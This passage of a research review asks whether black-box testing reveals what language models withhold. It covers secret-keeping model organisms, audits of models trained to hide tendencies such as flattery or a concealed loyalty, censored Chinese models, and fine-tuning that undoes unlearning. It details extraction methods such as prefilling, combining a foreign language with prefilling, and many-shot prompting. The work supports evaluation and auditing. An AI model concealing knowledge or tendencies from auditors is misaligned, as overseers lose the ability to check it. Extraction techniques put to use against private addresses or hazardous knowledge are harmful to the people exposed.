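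The definition requires the probe to beat every external score, but an experiment can include only a few. The comparison also favoured the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the three external scores had no training. A classifier trained on output probabilities might have matched the probe, and so might a better-worded prompt asking the model to judge the answer.

In the task that Villuri and colleagues studied, the output scores contained nearly all the information available to the probe. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, half of which called for "no", so its text showed no ability to tell valid from invalid conclusions. Yet the margin between its scores for "yes" and "no", which anyone with access to the output probabilities can calculate, separated the two with an AUC of 0.89. The margin always favoured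 "yes", and moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt, which requires only a text interface, worked about as well. The probe's remaining advantage in AUC was 0.076 for this model and 0.008 for one with 8 billion weights.

This doesn't explain the 40% figure. *K* compares answers to the same question, so an offset that raises every answer's score equally doesn't change it. The logic task also put everything the model needed into the prompt, whereas Gekhman and colleagues asked for facts that the model had to recall. But the result does show that a probe's success doesn't prove that black-box testing would have failed. In the logic task, testers could have recovered most of the missing information by rewriting the prompt.

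### Larger models and rarer facts

Results from three small 2024 models are, on their own, weak evidence about current models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using only inputs and outputs. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer four short questions about it, two in each direction (for example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?").

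The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Some of the difference comes from the stricter standard for recall. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. Still, the study used no probe, so the doubts about probes don't apply to it. The same weights produced a fact in one context and failed to produce it in another.

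The gap between what the model had encoded and what it could recall was largest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia articles and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Ines Varga's address is much more obscure than anything in Wikipedia. If the pattern extends that far, asking directly for the address is a particularly poor test of whether a model has encoded it.

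The result may not extend to rarely published facts, because a model may never have stored an address that appeared on four pages. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. Sensitive facts also differ from the facts tested here because developers train models to refuse to give them. A technique that overcomes failed recall may not overcome refusal, or vice versa. Researchers have also used probes on models trained to withhold facts, which is a closer match. For hazardous knowledge, it isn't clear how to apply *K*, since a laboratory procedure has no obvious list of plausible wrong answers.

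### Recognising an answer and producing it

Recognising an answer is easier than producing it because the answer is already given. Calderon and colleagues found that most models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer. GPT-5's score fell from 82.9% to 74%. Reversed questions were no harder than the originals when the models could choose from four options.

To extract a fact that a model recognises but does not produce, an attacker needs a list of candidate answers. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two attacks on a sentence with a name or other personal detail blanked out. In the first, the attacker has a list that includes the right answer, inserts each candidate into the sentence, and picks the version to which the model gives the highest probability. The paper calls this attacker "significantly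 more powerful" than one without a list. In the second, the attacker has to sample candidates from the model before ranking them, as *R.R* (2025) also does, so the true answer is never ranked if the model never produces it.

Gekhman and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy. The models' single most likely answer was correct for 21.2% of questions. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the true answer to the list whenever it was missing raised it to 32.0%. Most of the potential gain was therefore available only to someone who already had the answer.

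The number of candidate answers also matters. Suppose a score ranks Ines Varga's true address above a random wrong one 99% of the time. A stalker who has narrowed the search to 20 addresses will probably find hers at the top. If the list contains all 20,000 addresses in the town, about 200 wrong ones will rank above hers. For some withheld facts, such as whether soldiers fired on a crowd, anyone can list the possible answers.

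Testers have an advantage over most extractors because they can ask about facts they already know. For example, they can ask a model to pick a person's true address from a list of ten, and so learn that it holds addresses of that kind even if it would never produce one unprompted. The model may refuse to answer, and a correct answer does not show that users could extract the address. Similarly, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites earlier work reporting that how easily an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data does not directly predict how easily the attacker can extract it.

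Extractors can sometimes work without a list by choosing one token at a time, since a model usually has only a few serious candidates for each token. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, found that about 90% of training sequences were partly memorised, meaning that the model, given the opening, ranked some but not all of the following tokens first. At each step, their method compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model and picks the token that training seems to have made more likely. It recovered some ten-token passages that ordinary generation had missed entirely, in which the model had misranked one or two tokens. The method needs the probabilities of the top 20 tokens, so a tester who sees only text could not use it.

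### Step-by-step reasoning as a later technique

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides a natural test of whether a new technique draws out facts that earlier methods missed. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used three models in which reasoning can be switched on or off, so both modes used the same weights. They asked two sets of 1,000 factual questions, sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode, and counted the questions with at least one correct answer.

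Reasoning raised the count for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The advantage often grew with the number of samples, whereas it should have shrunk if reasoning only made already likely answers more likely. A tester who sampled 100 answers with reasoning off would have concluded that the model lacked facts that the same model produced with reasoning on.

Reasoning helps with questions like "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?", even though they have no steps to work through. The researchers found two causes. The first is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The second is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. With reasoning off, the model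 named the wrong king, but with reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the tenth, Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers put the related facts into the prompt and left out the statement that revealed the answer.

Any black-box tester could use that last method, and so could a user who already knows a lot about Ines Varga. Both would need to check the output, however. On one of the question sets, 71.1% of final answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false.

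Reasoning could also help a model work out an answer it hasn't encoded, but Calderon and colleagues found that this was less common. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and only 5–20% of those that were not encoded.

Testers could have anticipated part of this, because by 2022 researchers had published the technique of asking a model to think step by step. But the request alone achieves little. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) measured gains of just over 1% from adding it for GPT-OSS-20B, a model that already reasons. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reasoning* that the request helped three older models inconsistently. The larger gains came from models trained to reason, and a tester with only text access to an older model could not have reproduced that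 training.

Yang and colleagues recovered more facts from the older models by training them directly on recall. They rewarded correct answers to one set of questions, given without any reasoning, and then tested the models on different facts. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms. The retrained model correctly answered 6–13% of the questions that the original model had got wrong in all 128 samples. But the original model could usually produce these newly recovered answers within 256 samples, so more sampling would have been enough to recover most of them.

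None of these studies retested the questions that the 2024 models failed 1,000 times while the probe ranked the true answer first. Retesting them with reasoning or retraining would show whether a probe can predict which facts a later technique will extract.

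## Experiments on models known to be withholding something

When testers ask a commercial model for private addresses and get none, either the model holds none or the testers failed to extract them. The two cases look the same from outside, so nobody can count the failures. Researchers get around this by training a model to keep a particular secret and then asking a tester who doesn't know the secret to find it. (Password-locked models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, and models that have undergone unlearning also withhold something known, but researchers have mostly tested those by retraining them.)

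### A secret word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy had its own secret word, a common English noun, which it hinted at but never said, even when a player guessed correctly. The word appeared nowhere in the training conversations, so each copy had to infer it from the hints it was learning to imitate.

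The researchers gave each method ten attempts per model. The table shows how often at least one attempt produced the word.

| Method | What the tester needs | Models whose word came out |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | Text only | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts written by another AI model | Text only | 17.5% |
| Prefilling at the start of a conversation | Prefilling | 15% |
| Prefilling after three rounds of the game | Prefilling | 70% |
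| Asking for hints and letting another model guess | Text only | 95% |
| Logit lens, one candidate per attempt | Activations | 35% |
| Logit lens, five candidates per attempt | Activations | 75% |

The logit lens is a white-box tool that shows which word a model would produce if its computation stopped partway through. With five candidates per attempt, it did about as well as the better version of prefilling, but it used up to 50 guesses per model, compared with ten for prefilling.

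Prefilling revealed few of the words at the start of a conversation but most of them after a few rounds of play. Testers who tried it only at the start would have missed most of the words, even with the right technique.

The most successful method worked because the model's only task was to give hints. This makes the experiment less representative of real secrets, because a model that refuses to reveal Ines Varga's address doesn't give hints about her street.

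### Three kinds of secret

Five months later, Cywiński and colleagues published a larger comparison of models with three kinds of secret. The first kind of model again had a secret word. The second received an instruction in each prompt written in Base64, a simple code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It followed the instruction, such as to reply in Polish, but had learned never to reveal the instruction's content. The third gave advice suited to a user of one gender and denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

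The trained models had clearly learned their secrets. On tasks that required the secret, they did about as well as untrained models that had it in their prompt.

A smaller AI model then acted as auditor. It was given one exchange with the secret-keeping model, the output of one tool, and the kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. The figures below are for prompts that demanded the secret outright. For the instruction, they rate how close in meaning the best of the five guesses came, from 0 to 100, so they aren't strictly success rates.

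| Tool | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| More random sampling | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |
| Filling the prompt with example dialogues | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Prefilling the model's reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| Adding noise to the activations (white-box) | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
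| Best tool for reading the activations (white-box) | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |

Prefilling and a closely related method, having the model write the user's message, beat every white-box tool at extracting the hidden instruction and gender. The margin was about 45 points for the instruction and about 11 for gender. Nearly every method failed to extract the secret word.

The white-box tools did much better on ordinary prompts, such as requests for a hint or for exercise advice, raising the auditor's success from 42% to 85% for the secret word and from 52% to 85% for gender. They gave almost no help when the researchers applied them to the original model, which had not yet learned the secret. This control shows that the tools were detecting something the model had learned, not supplying the answer themselves. The probe studies had no equally direct check.

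The same tools scored only 4% when the prompt demanded the word. According to Cywiński and colleagues, this is because a model can refuse a direct demand without computing anything about its secret, so on most attempts the activations contain little information about it. White-box testers therefore still have to find a suitable prompt. If a model refuses every question about private addresses in the same way, its activations during the refusal may reveal little about where Ines Varga lives.

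### What the best methods require

The two best methods don't require access to the model's internals, but the tester must control the input format to write the beginning of the model's or the user's message. Chat windows don't allow this, and neither do many of the interfaces that developers sell to programmers.

Testers with only a chat window would have been limited to the first three rows of the table, where the best result for gender is 60%, compared with 50% for chance. So controlling the format made more difference than seeing the activations did. Whether this study is a success or a failure for black-box testing depends on whether prefilling counts as black-box testing.

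If a developer gives testers only a chat window and later publishes the weights, every user with suitable hardware can prefill the model's responses, which the testers could not do. The developer can close this part of the gap between testers and users with little effort by letting testers prefill.

The wording of the prefilled text also mattered. In trial runs on the gender models, ten openings gave success rates from 45% to 88%, and five of them did about as well as chance. For the encoded instruction, all ten scored 98% or more. The researchers chose the best opening for each kind of secret using trial prompts whose answers they knew. Testers of a commercial model have no such answers, so they could easily choose a poor opening. They could select the wording by testing it on a model with a planted secret, but it might not work as well on the commercial model.

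### Why the secret word resisted

When the researchers prefilled the reply, the secret-word models rarely refused, but they usually named the wrong word. The researchers suspect that training had suppressed one particular English word but not the underlying concept, so they asked for the word in other languages. The models still refused. When the researchers asked in another language and also prefilled the reply, the success rate rose dramatically.

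Cywiński and colleagues regard this as a quirk of how they trained these models, and they may be right. It still illustrates a general difficulty. Testers who tried the two techniques separately would have recorded two failures and might well have concluded that the word was safe. With 20 techniques there are 190 possible pairs, and few test teams have time to try them all. (The paper also describes adding noise during prefilling as highly effective for the secret word, but in its main results this only moved the figure from 4.3% to 4.7%.)

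The study has limits that could shift the results in either direction. The auditors were small models that saw a single exchange, and a person or a stronger model might have uncovered the secrets in a longer conversation without any special tool. The secrets came from one short round of training, while commercial models go through several long ones, which may spread secrets more widely through the model and make them harder to find.

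In an earlier draft of the paper, all the training data for the word and gender models related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the white-box tools look unrealistically good at finding the word. The corrected version mixes in ten times as much unrelated conversation. The models in the May 2025 study learned from conversations about the game, so its white-box figures may be too high for the same reason.

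### Newer tools on the same kinds of model

The secret-keeping models are public, so other researchers can try later techniques on them. This is close to the experiment needed to measure the gap between what testers find before release and what users extract afterward, except that it uses toy models.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The training data included no activations from secret-keeping models. On direct demands for the secret word, this tool was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best white-box tool from two months earlier. On the encoded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier tools. It equalled or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret, but prefilling remained far ahead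 on the instruction. The comparison didn't include prefilling combined with another language.

The tool is right only 21% of the time, so a tester who doesn't already know the word would have to pick it out from a larger number of wrong answers. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the tool is often wrong and gives an answer even when it has little evidence.

Another of their experiments is closer to the case of personal data. They trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, covering details such as favourite food and country of origin, and didn't train them to hide anything. When asked open questions, the models gave the right detail more than 80% of the time. The activation tool, given only the person's name as a prompt, recovered about 14% of the details from these models. Asking open questions therefore worked much better than looking inside the models, but when the researchers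 turned them into yes-or-no questions, the models did little better than chance.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows how easily knowledge of the secret can influence the results. The method sorts activations into clusters and looks for clusters that are much more common in the secret-keeping model than in the original. When the researchers searched the clusters for the secret word, they found one with the word among its top four candidates in 17 of 21 secret-word models. When a fixed rule selected two clusters per model instead, the word was among the top candidates in 13.

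Stricter training can make a model answer much less often without removing the secret. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), secret-word models with stricter training refused far more often than cooperative ones. The paper cautions that a word missing from the replies may still be present in the activations.

### Testers who don't know what to look for

The auditors in these experiments knew that they were looking for a word, an instruction or a gender. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing without that kind of hint. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten predictions about its hidden tendency, succeeding if any of them was right. These secrets are mostly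 habits rather than pieces of information, so the results may not carry over to addresses or recipes.

Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Access to prefilling and two similar techniques did not help (34.5–35.0%). But when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the same techniques, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%, the best results in the study. The agent often had not used the techniques available to it. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of them, continuing plain text outside the chat format, the agent never tried it. Readers can therefore infer little about what a test team would have found from a list of the techniques it had.

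White-box tools raised average success from 40% to 47% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, which was still well below the results with the best black-box tools. They slightly reduced performance on models with the strongest training against confession, partly because misleading output led the agent to investigate problems that didn't exist.

The way researchers planted the secret mattered as much as the choice of tool. Average success across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group best resembles future commercial models. This makes it hard to use success rates on planted secrets to estimate how much testers of a real model would miss.

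A narrower secret can be even harder to detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty when testers did not know whom it served, and seldom detected it even when they did. This problem is milder for personal data, because testers already know to look for things like home addresses. It is more serious for facts that a developer has quietly trained a model to withhold, because testers may not know which topics to try.

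*Seamless Deception* (2026) also reports that black-box audits miss concealed knowledge, and it calls for auditors to receive the weights of new models. The experiments on known secrets support that recommendation. Testers who have the weights can read the activations, and they can also prefill, continue plain text and use any other input format. The secrets came out mostly through these input formats.

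### Models that developers trained to censor

Casademunt and colleagues studied Chinese models that had learned to censor political topics during normal development, rather than models with secrets planted by researchers. They wanted to know how much of the truth each technique could bring out.

They wrote 90 test questions on 12 topics, including the Tiananmen protests, Tibet and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. To find out what a complete answer would contain, they had GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model from OpenAI, answer each question 20 times. They kept more than 1,500 facts that came up at least three times and that another model judged correct. Each censored model then answered every question ten times, and an AI grader checked which facts each answer stated, left out or contradicted.

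A single ordinary answer from Qwen3-32B stated 45% of the reference facts on average. Collecting ten such answers raised the figure to 69%, where a fact counted as stated if the answers got it right more often than they contradicted it.

Two black-box techniques stood out. One has the model continue plain text outside the chat format. The other puts 16 of the model's own correct answers to unrelated factual questions into the prompt before asking the sensitive question. The table shows the share of reference facts the model stated across ten answers.

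| Model | Ordinary questions | Continuing plain text | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 60.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, scored 97.8% on the same measure. The techniques therefore brought the larger models much closer to an uncensored one, although the researchers had tuned the techniques on the two smaller Qwen3 models. Asking DeepSeek-R1 each question ten times in the usual way would have produced about a quarter of the facts, while ten attempts with examples in the prompt would have produced nearly all of them.

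The technique with examples needs no special access, since anyone with a chat window could create much the same context by first asking a series of harmless factual questions. The subject of the examples doesn't matter much, because unrelated chat also made the answers more honest. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that a long context weakens the model's defences. If so, ordinary users might come across withheld facts by accident when they reach a sensitive topic late in a long conversation, while a tester who opens a new chat for every question would miss them.

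White-box methods did about as well as the best black-box ones on Qwen3-32B, but not on the smaller model, where pushing the activations towards truthful answers brought out 39.5% of the facts, compared with 60.9% for having it continue plain text. The best result for that model, 73.2%, came from fine-tuning it on examples of honesty unrelated to China. None of the techniques used data about the censored topics, so the facts must have come from the models themselves.

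### False answers that remained

No technique removed all the false answers. The share of answers that contradicted at least one reference fact fell from 37% to 17% at best for Qwen3-32B, and from 38% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the remaining false answers may have nothing to do with censorship, since GPT-4.1 mini contradicted a reference fact in 4% of its answers.

The researchers could spot the false answers because they had the reference facts. Testers without those facts can use the censored model itself to detect some false answers. When Qwen3-32B judged its own answers, presented as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and only 8% of the truthful ones. A probe on its activations caught slightly more of the untruthful answers (86%) but also flagged 43% of the truthful ones. On the smaller model, the two approaches were about equally accurate overall.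 These figures leave out answers that the researchers found hard to classify, so a tester would probably do somewhat worse.

A tester with only a text interface could therefore use a censored model to find out where it is being untruthful, but would still have to ask about the right topic.

### How the choice of questions affects the result

The researchers started with 960 questions. Qwen3-32B answered each one five times, and a grader scored every answer for accuracy, giving about 0 for a false answer, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a true one. The study used the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, ten of them for tuning the techniques.

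Under this rule, a question the model always refused would average 50 and tend to drop out, while one with four false answers and one true answer would average 20 and tend to stay in. The study therefore concentrates on questions the model answered, usually wrongly but sometimes correctly.

This makes ordinary questioning look better than it would on questions the model always refuses. Casademunt and colleagues say they could have assembled a set of such questions, and that the starting scores would then have been much lower. They expect that removing the model's internal refusal signal would have been the most effective technique on that set and would have undone most of the censorship. In that respect, the table probably understates how much a good technique can add.

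The choice of questions, however, limits what the study shows about the gap between testers and users. Testers who repeated one of these questions would occasionally get a true answer that contradicted the others, and would know that something was wrong. The study provides much less evidence about the facts that testers are most likely to miss, which are those a model never states under ordinary questioning.

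The reference facts are also fairly well known, because an ordinary model had to mention each one in at least three of 20 answers. Calderon and colleagues found that models have more trouble recalling obscure facts, so the figures for a little-known arrest in a provincial town might be much lower.

### Planted secrets compared with natural ones

The techniques ranked very differently in the two kinds of experiment. Having the model write the user's next message was the best method in the October 2025 study, scoring 97 for the instruction and 98 for the gender. On the Chinese models, it did worse than ordinary questions. For Qwen3-32B, it brought out 54% of the facts, compared with 69%. Filling the prompt with examples was almost useless against the planted secrets but was one of the best methods against censorship. A white-box tool that splits activations into labelled features identified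 the user's gender 87% of the time, but on the Chinese models it revealed little beyond what was already in the text.

A test team that had chosen its methods by trying them on planted secrets would have picked one of the worst methods for the censored models. This is probably because the planted secrecy applied mainly to the model's own replies, so having the model write as the user got around it. But Qwen3-32B usually continued past the user's message and wrote its own reply, which was still censored. The difference in how well examples worked may be due more to the experiments than to the secrets. The examples in the October study showed an assistant giving away other people's secrets, and the Gemma models had a context window of only about 8,000 tokens.

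It isn't clear whether planted secrets are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow training changes only a small and readable part of a model, which would make planted secrets easier to find. But training made the secret word harder to find, because it suppressed exactly the word that the testers needed.

Neither kind of secret closely resembles Ines Varga's address. The Tiananmen protests appear in many documents, so a large model has almost certainly learned about them, and censorship is the main obstacle to extracting the facts. The address appeared on four web pages, so the model may barely have stored it, and a technique that only overcomes refusal might produce a confident wrong answer.

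The natural experiments also lack some of the certainty about what a model knows that makes planted secrets useful. With examples in the prompt, 4.4% of the reference facts did not appear in any of DeepSeek-R1's ten answers. The model may have withheld those facts or never learned them, so nobody knows how many to count as failures of the technique.

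## What testers recover when they retrain or alter a model

When a model does not state a fact in response to any of the testers' prompts, they can change the model and ask again. If a little fine-tuning on other material makes it state the fact, the weights probably already contained it, and a later user might extract it another way.

This argument can fail in two ways. The fine-tuning may have taught the model the fact, in which case the test doesn't show what the model held before. Or the model may already have held the fact, but no prompt that users try will make the model reveal it.

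To check that retraining didn't simply teach the model the answers, researchers train it on some facts and test it on others that nobody could work out from them. Suppose the council's list of objections gives the addresses of 500 people. Testers fine-tune the model to state 400 of them, then ask for the other 100, including Ines Varga's. Her address isn't in the training examples, so a correct answer suggests that the model already held it. The examples might still help it guess, since people who object to a building tend to live near the site. Testers should put a model whose original training data didn't include the list through the same fine-tuning and count how many of the 100 addresses it gets right.

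### Models that need a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models whose hidden abilities they could measure. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned these locked models on good answers without the password and checked how much of the hidden performance came back.

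On tasks that required a long answer, such as writing a program, one worked example was often enough to restore most of the model's ability. A single example cannot teach a model to program, so the ability must have been there already. Restoring it on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, the task closest to recalling facts, took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest that a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a page of code and is easier to memorise.

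Fine-tuning on one subject usually also restored performance on others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

Fine-tuning worked less well in conditions that real testers are likely to face. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below its true ability, however many examples it saw. When the researchers had no examples and could only reward correct answers, success depended on the locked model sometimes producing a correct answer by itself. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating a model that could hardly solve the problems, so it produced few correct answers to reward.

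Testers have more trouble writing good training examples for hazardous knowledge, because they may not know the correct procedure. Home addresses are easier, since testers can collect as many correct ones as they like.

A password is also a fairly shallow way to hide something. In a small artificial task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked after training. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that both prompting and further training easily unlock password-locked models, so a method that succeeds on them may fail on a model that hides its knowledge better. The paper describes newer test models built to resist prompting and further training.

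### Facts that unlearning hid

Developers don't normally lock their models with passwords, but they may try to remove knowledge by unlearning. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether the knowledge is really gone.

Their definition of removal is strict. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and treat the answer as a random variable *Y*. Let θ be the weights after ordinary training and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone only if the two have no mutual information:

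*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0.

Someone who could study the weights after unlearning for as long as they liked would learn nothing about the answer. For example, the weights would not be predictably different if Ines Varga lived on another street.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by training on some facts and testing on others. They used four sets of questions:

- the years in which major events of the 20th century took place
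- academic questions, grouped so that one group gives little help with another
- questions about hazardous knowledge, with overlapping ones removed
- random birth years for invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model.

Researchers applied three unlearning methods, mainly to Llama 3 8B. One pushes the model away from predicting the unwanted text, one disrupts its activations when it reads such text, and one trains it on wrong answers. The researchers then retrained the model on 628 of the unlearned facts and tested it on another 157.

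Their measure, the recovery rate, is the accuracy of the unlearned model after this retraining, divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. For the three sets of facts learned in pre-training, it was at least 88% with every method, provided the unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge. On the historical dates, the researchers strengthened one method until the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the dates the model was supposed to have forgotten.

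The 88% is the recovered accuracy as a share of the original model's accuracy, not of the accuracy that was lost. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. That score is 45 points above guessing, compared with 55 for the original, so the model would have a little over 80% of the original's knowledge.

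The result was different for the invented birthdays, where the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays got up to 31.2% right after the same retraining, so retraining recovered almost nothing in those two cases. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially in the model and are easier to erase. If so, experiments in which researchers teach a model facts and then remove them make unlearning look more thorough than it is. The model learned Ines Varga's address in pre-training, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to her case.

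The researchers also built a case in which they knew the facts were still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then did the unlearning only in the second half. The model learned to hide some people's birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, about the same as for the birthdays it had never hidden.

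Failing to recover any facts would be weaker evidence than recovering them, because if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, training on some might not uncover the rest. Retraining can still recover knowledge that a probe misses. Deeb and Roger point out that probes recover little knowledge from models treated with one common unlearning method, although jailbreaks still extract it.

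### Models that never had the information

If fast recovery means that a model held the information, a model that never had it should learn it slowly. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide this comparison in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed 8.42% of the main training text. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on questions about biological threats.

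The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. That was over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. By contrast, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) undid the best unlearning methods they tested within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

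O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on unrelated encyclopedia articles, and the models' knowledge of biological threats did not improve. But the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. The articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken model about biological threats, so it must still have had that knowledge despite the safeguard.

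Che and colleagues have a similar result, though it is harder to interpret. For six of eight unlearning methods, a single training step on harmless biology papers raised the score on a test of hazardous biology by more than 25 percentage points. Some of this may be recovered exam technique. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the same test, so a model could rise from 25% to 46% without recalling one fact. (They screened their own questions to make such tricks less useful.)

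Filtering may work even better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Removing whole documents left the largest model as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power, while removing individual tokens left it as weak as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. They note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Similarly, an address in the middle of long council minutes could survive a filter that judges only whole documents.

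A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts into the prompt. This is dangerous, but it is not extraction as defined here, because the information comes from the user. The same is true when an attacker retrains a filtered model on hazardous text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of one of O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs at about $50, so computing costs would not stop such an attacker. Good data may be harder to get, since O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the collection of texts and questions they used.

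If the developer can show that it removed private addresses before training, a model that reveals none in testing probably holds few. Without filtering, the same test result is weaker evidence. Testers need to see the filtering records to know whether the addresses were removed, and black-box access doesn't include those records.

### Whether altering a model predicts new attacks

The retraining experiments show that models often retain information they seem to have lost, but later users may not be able to extract it with prompts. Che and colleagues tested whether altering a model reveals how well it will resist attacks the tester has not tried.

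The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to remove hazardous biology knowledge, saving eight versions of the model during each. Adding one model that other researchers had published brought the total to 65. They attacked each model in eleven ways, five that changed only the input and six that altered the weights or activations. They used the input attacks as stand-ins for techniques that nobody has invented yet, and checked whether results from the other six attacks would have predicted how well the input attacks worked.

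The table shows test scores for the best version from four of the methods. Guessing gives about 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Disturbing activations on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Imitating a model that lacks the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Rerouting activations on hazardous text | 26% | 28% | 66% |
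| Adding noise to activations on hazardous text | 29% | 30% | 65% |

Altering the rerouted model restored nearly all of the knowledge, but a black-box tester who tried all five input attacks would have seen a score barely above guessing and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Across the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack in 64 cases. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied its own input attack, which only the authors affiliated with the institute knew, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. This test reasonably imitates a later user with an unfamiliar technique. It shows that fine-tuning usually gives a safe upper estimate of what input attacks can recover, though the five exceptions show that the estimate can be too low.

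However, the estimate can be far higher than what prompts will extract. On the rerouted model, it was 38 points above the best input attack. The order of the models was also wrong. Of the four methods in the table, the first was the most resistant to alteration but only the third most resistant to input attacks. A developer who relied on fine-tuning alone would treat nearly every unlearned model as if it had forgotten nothing, which is cautious but doesn't help in choosing between them.

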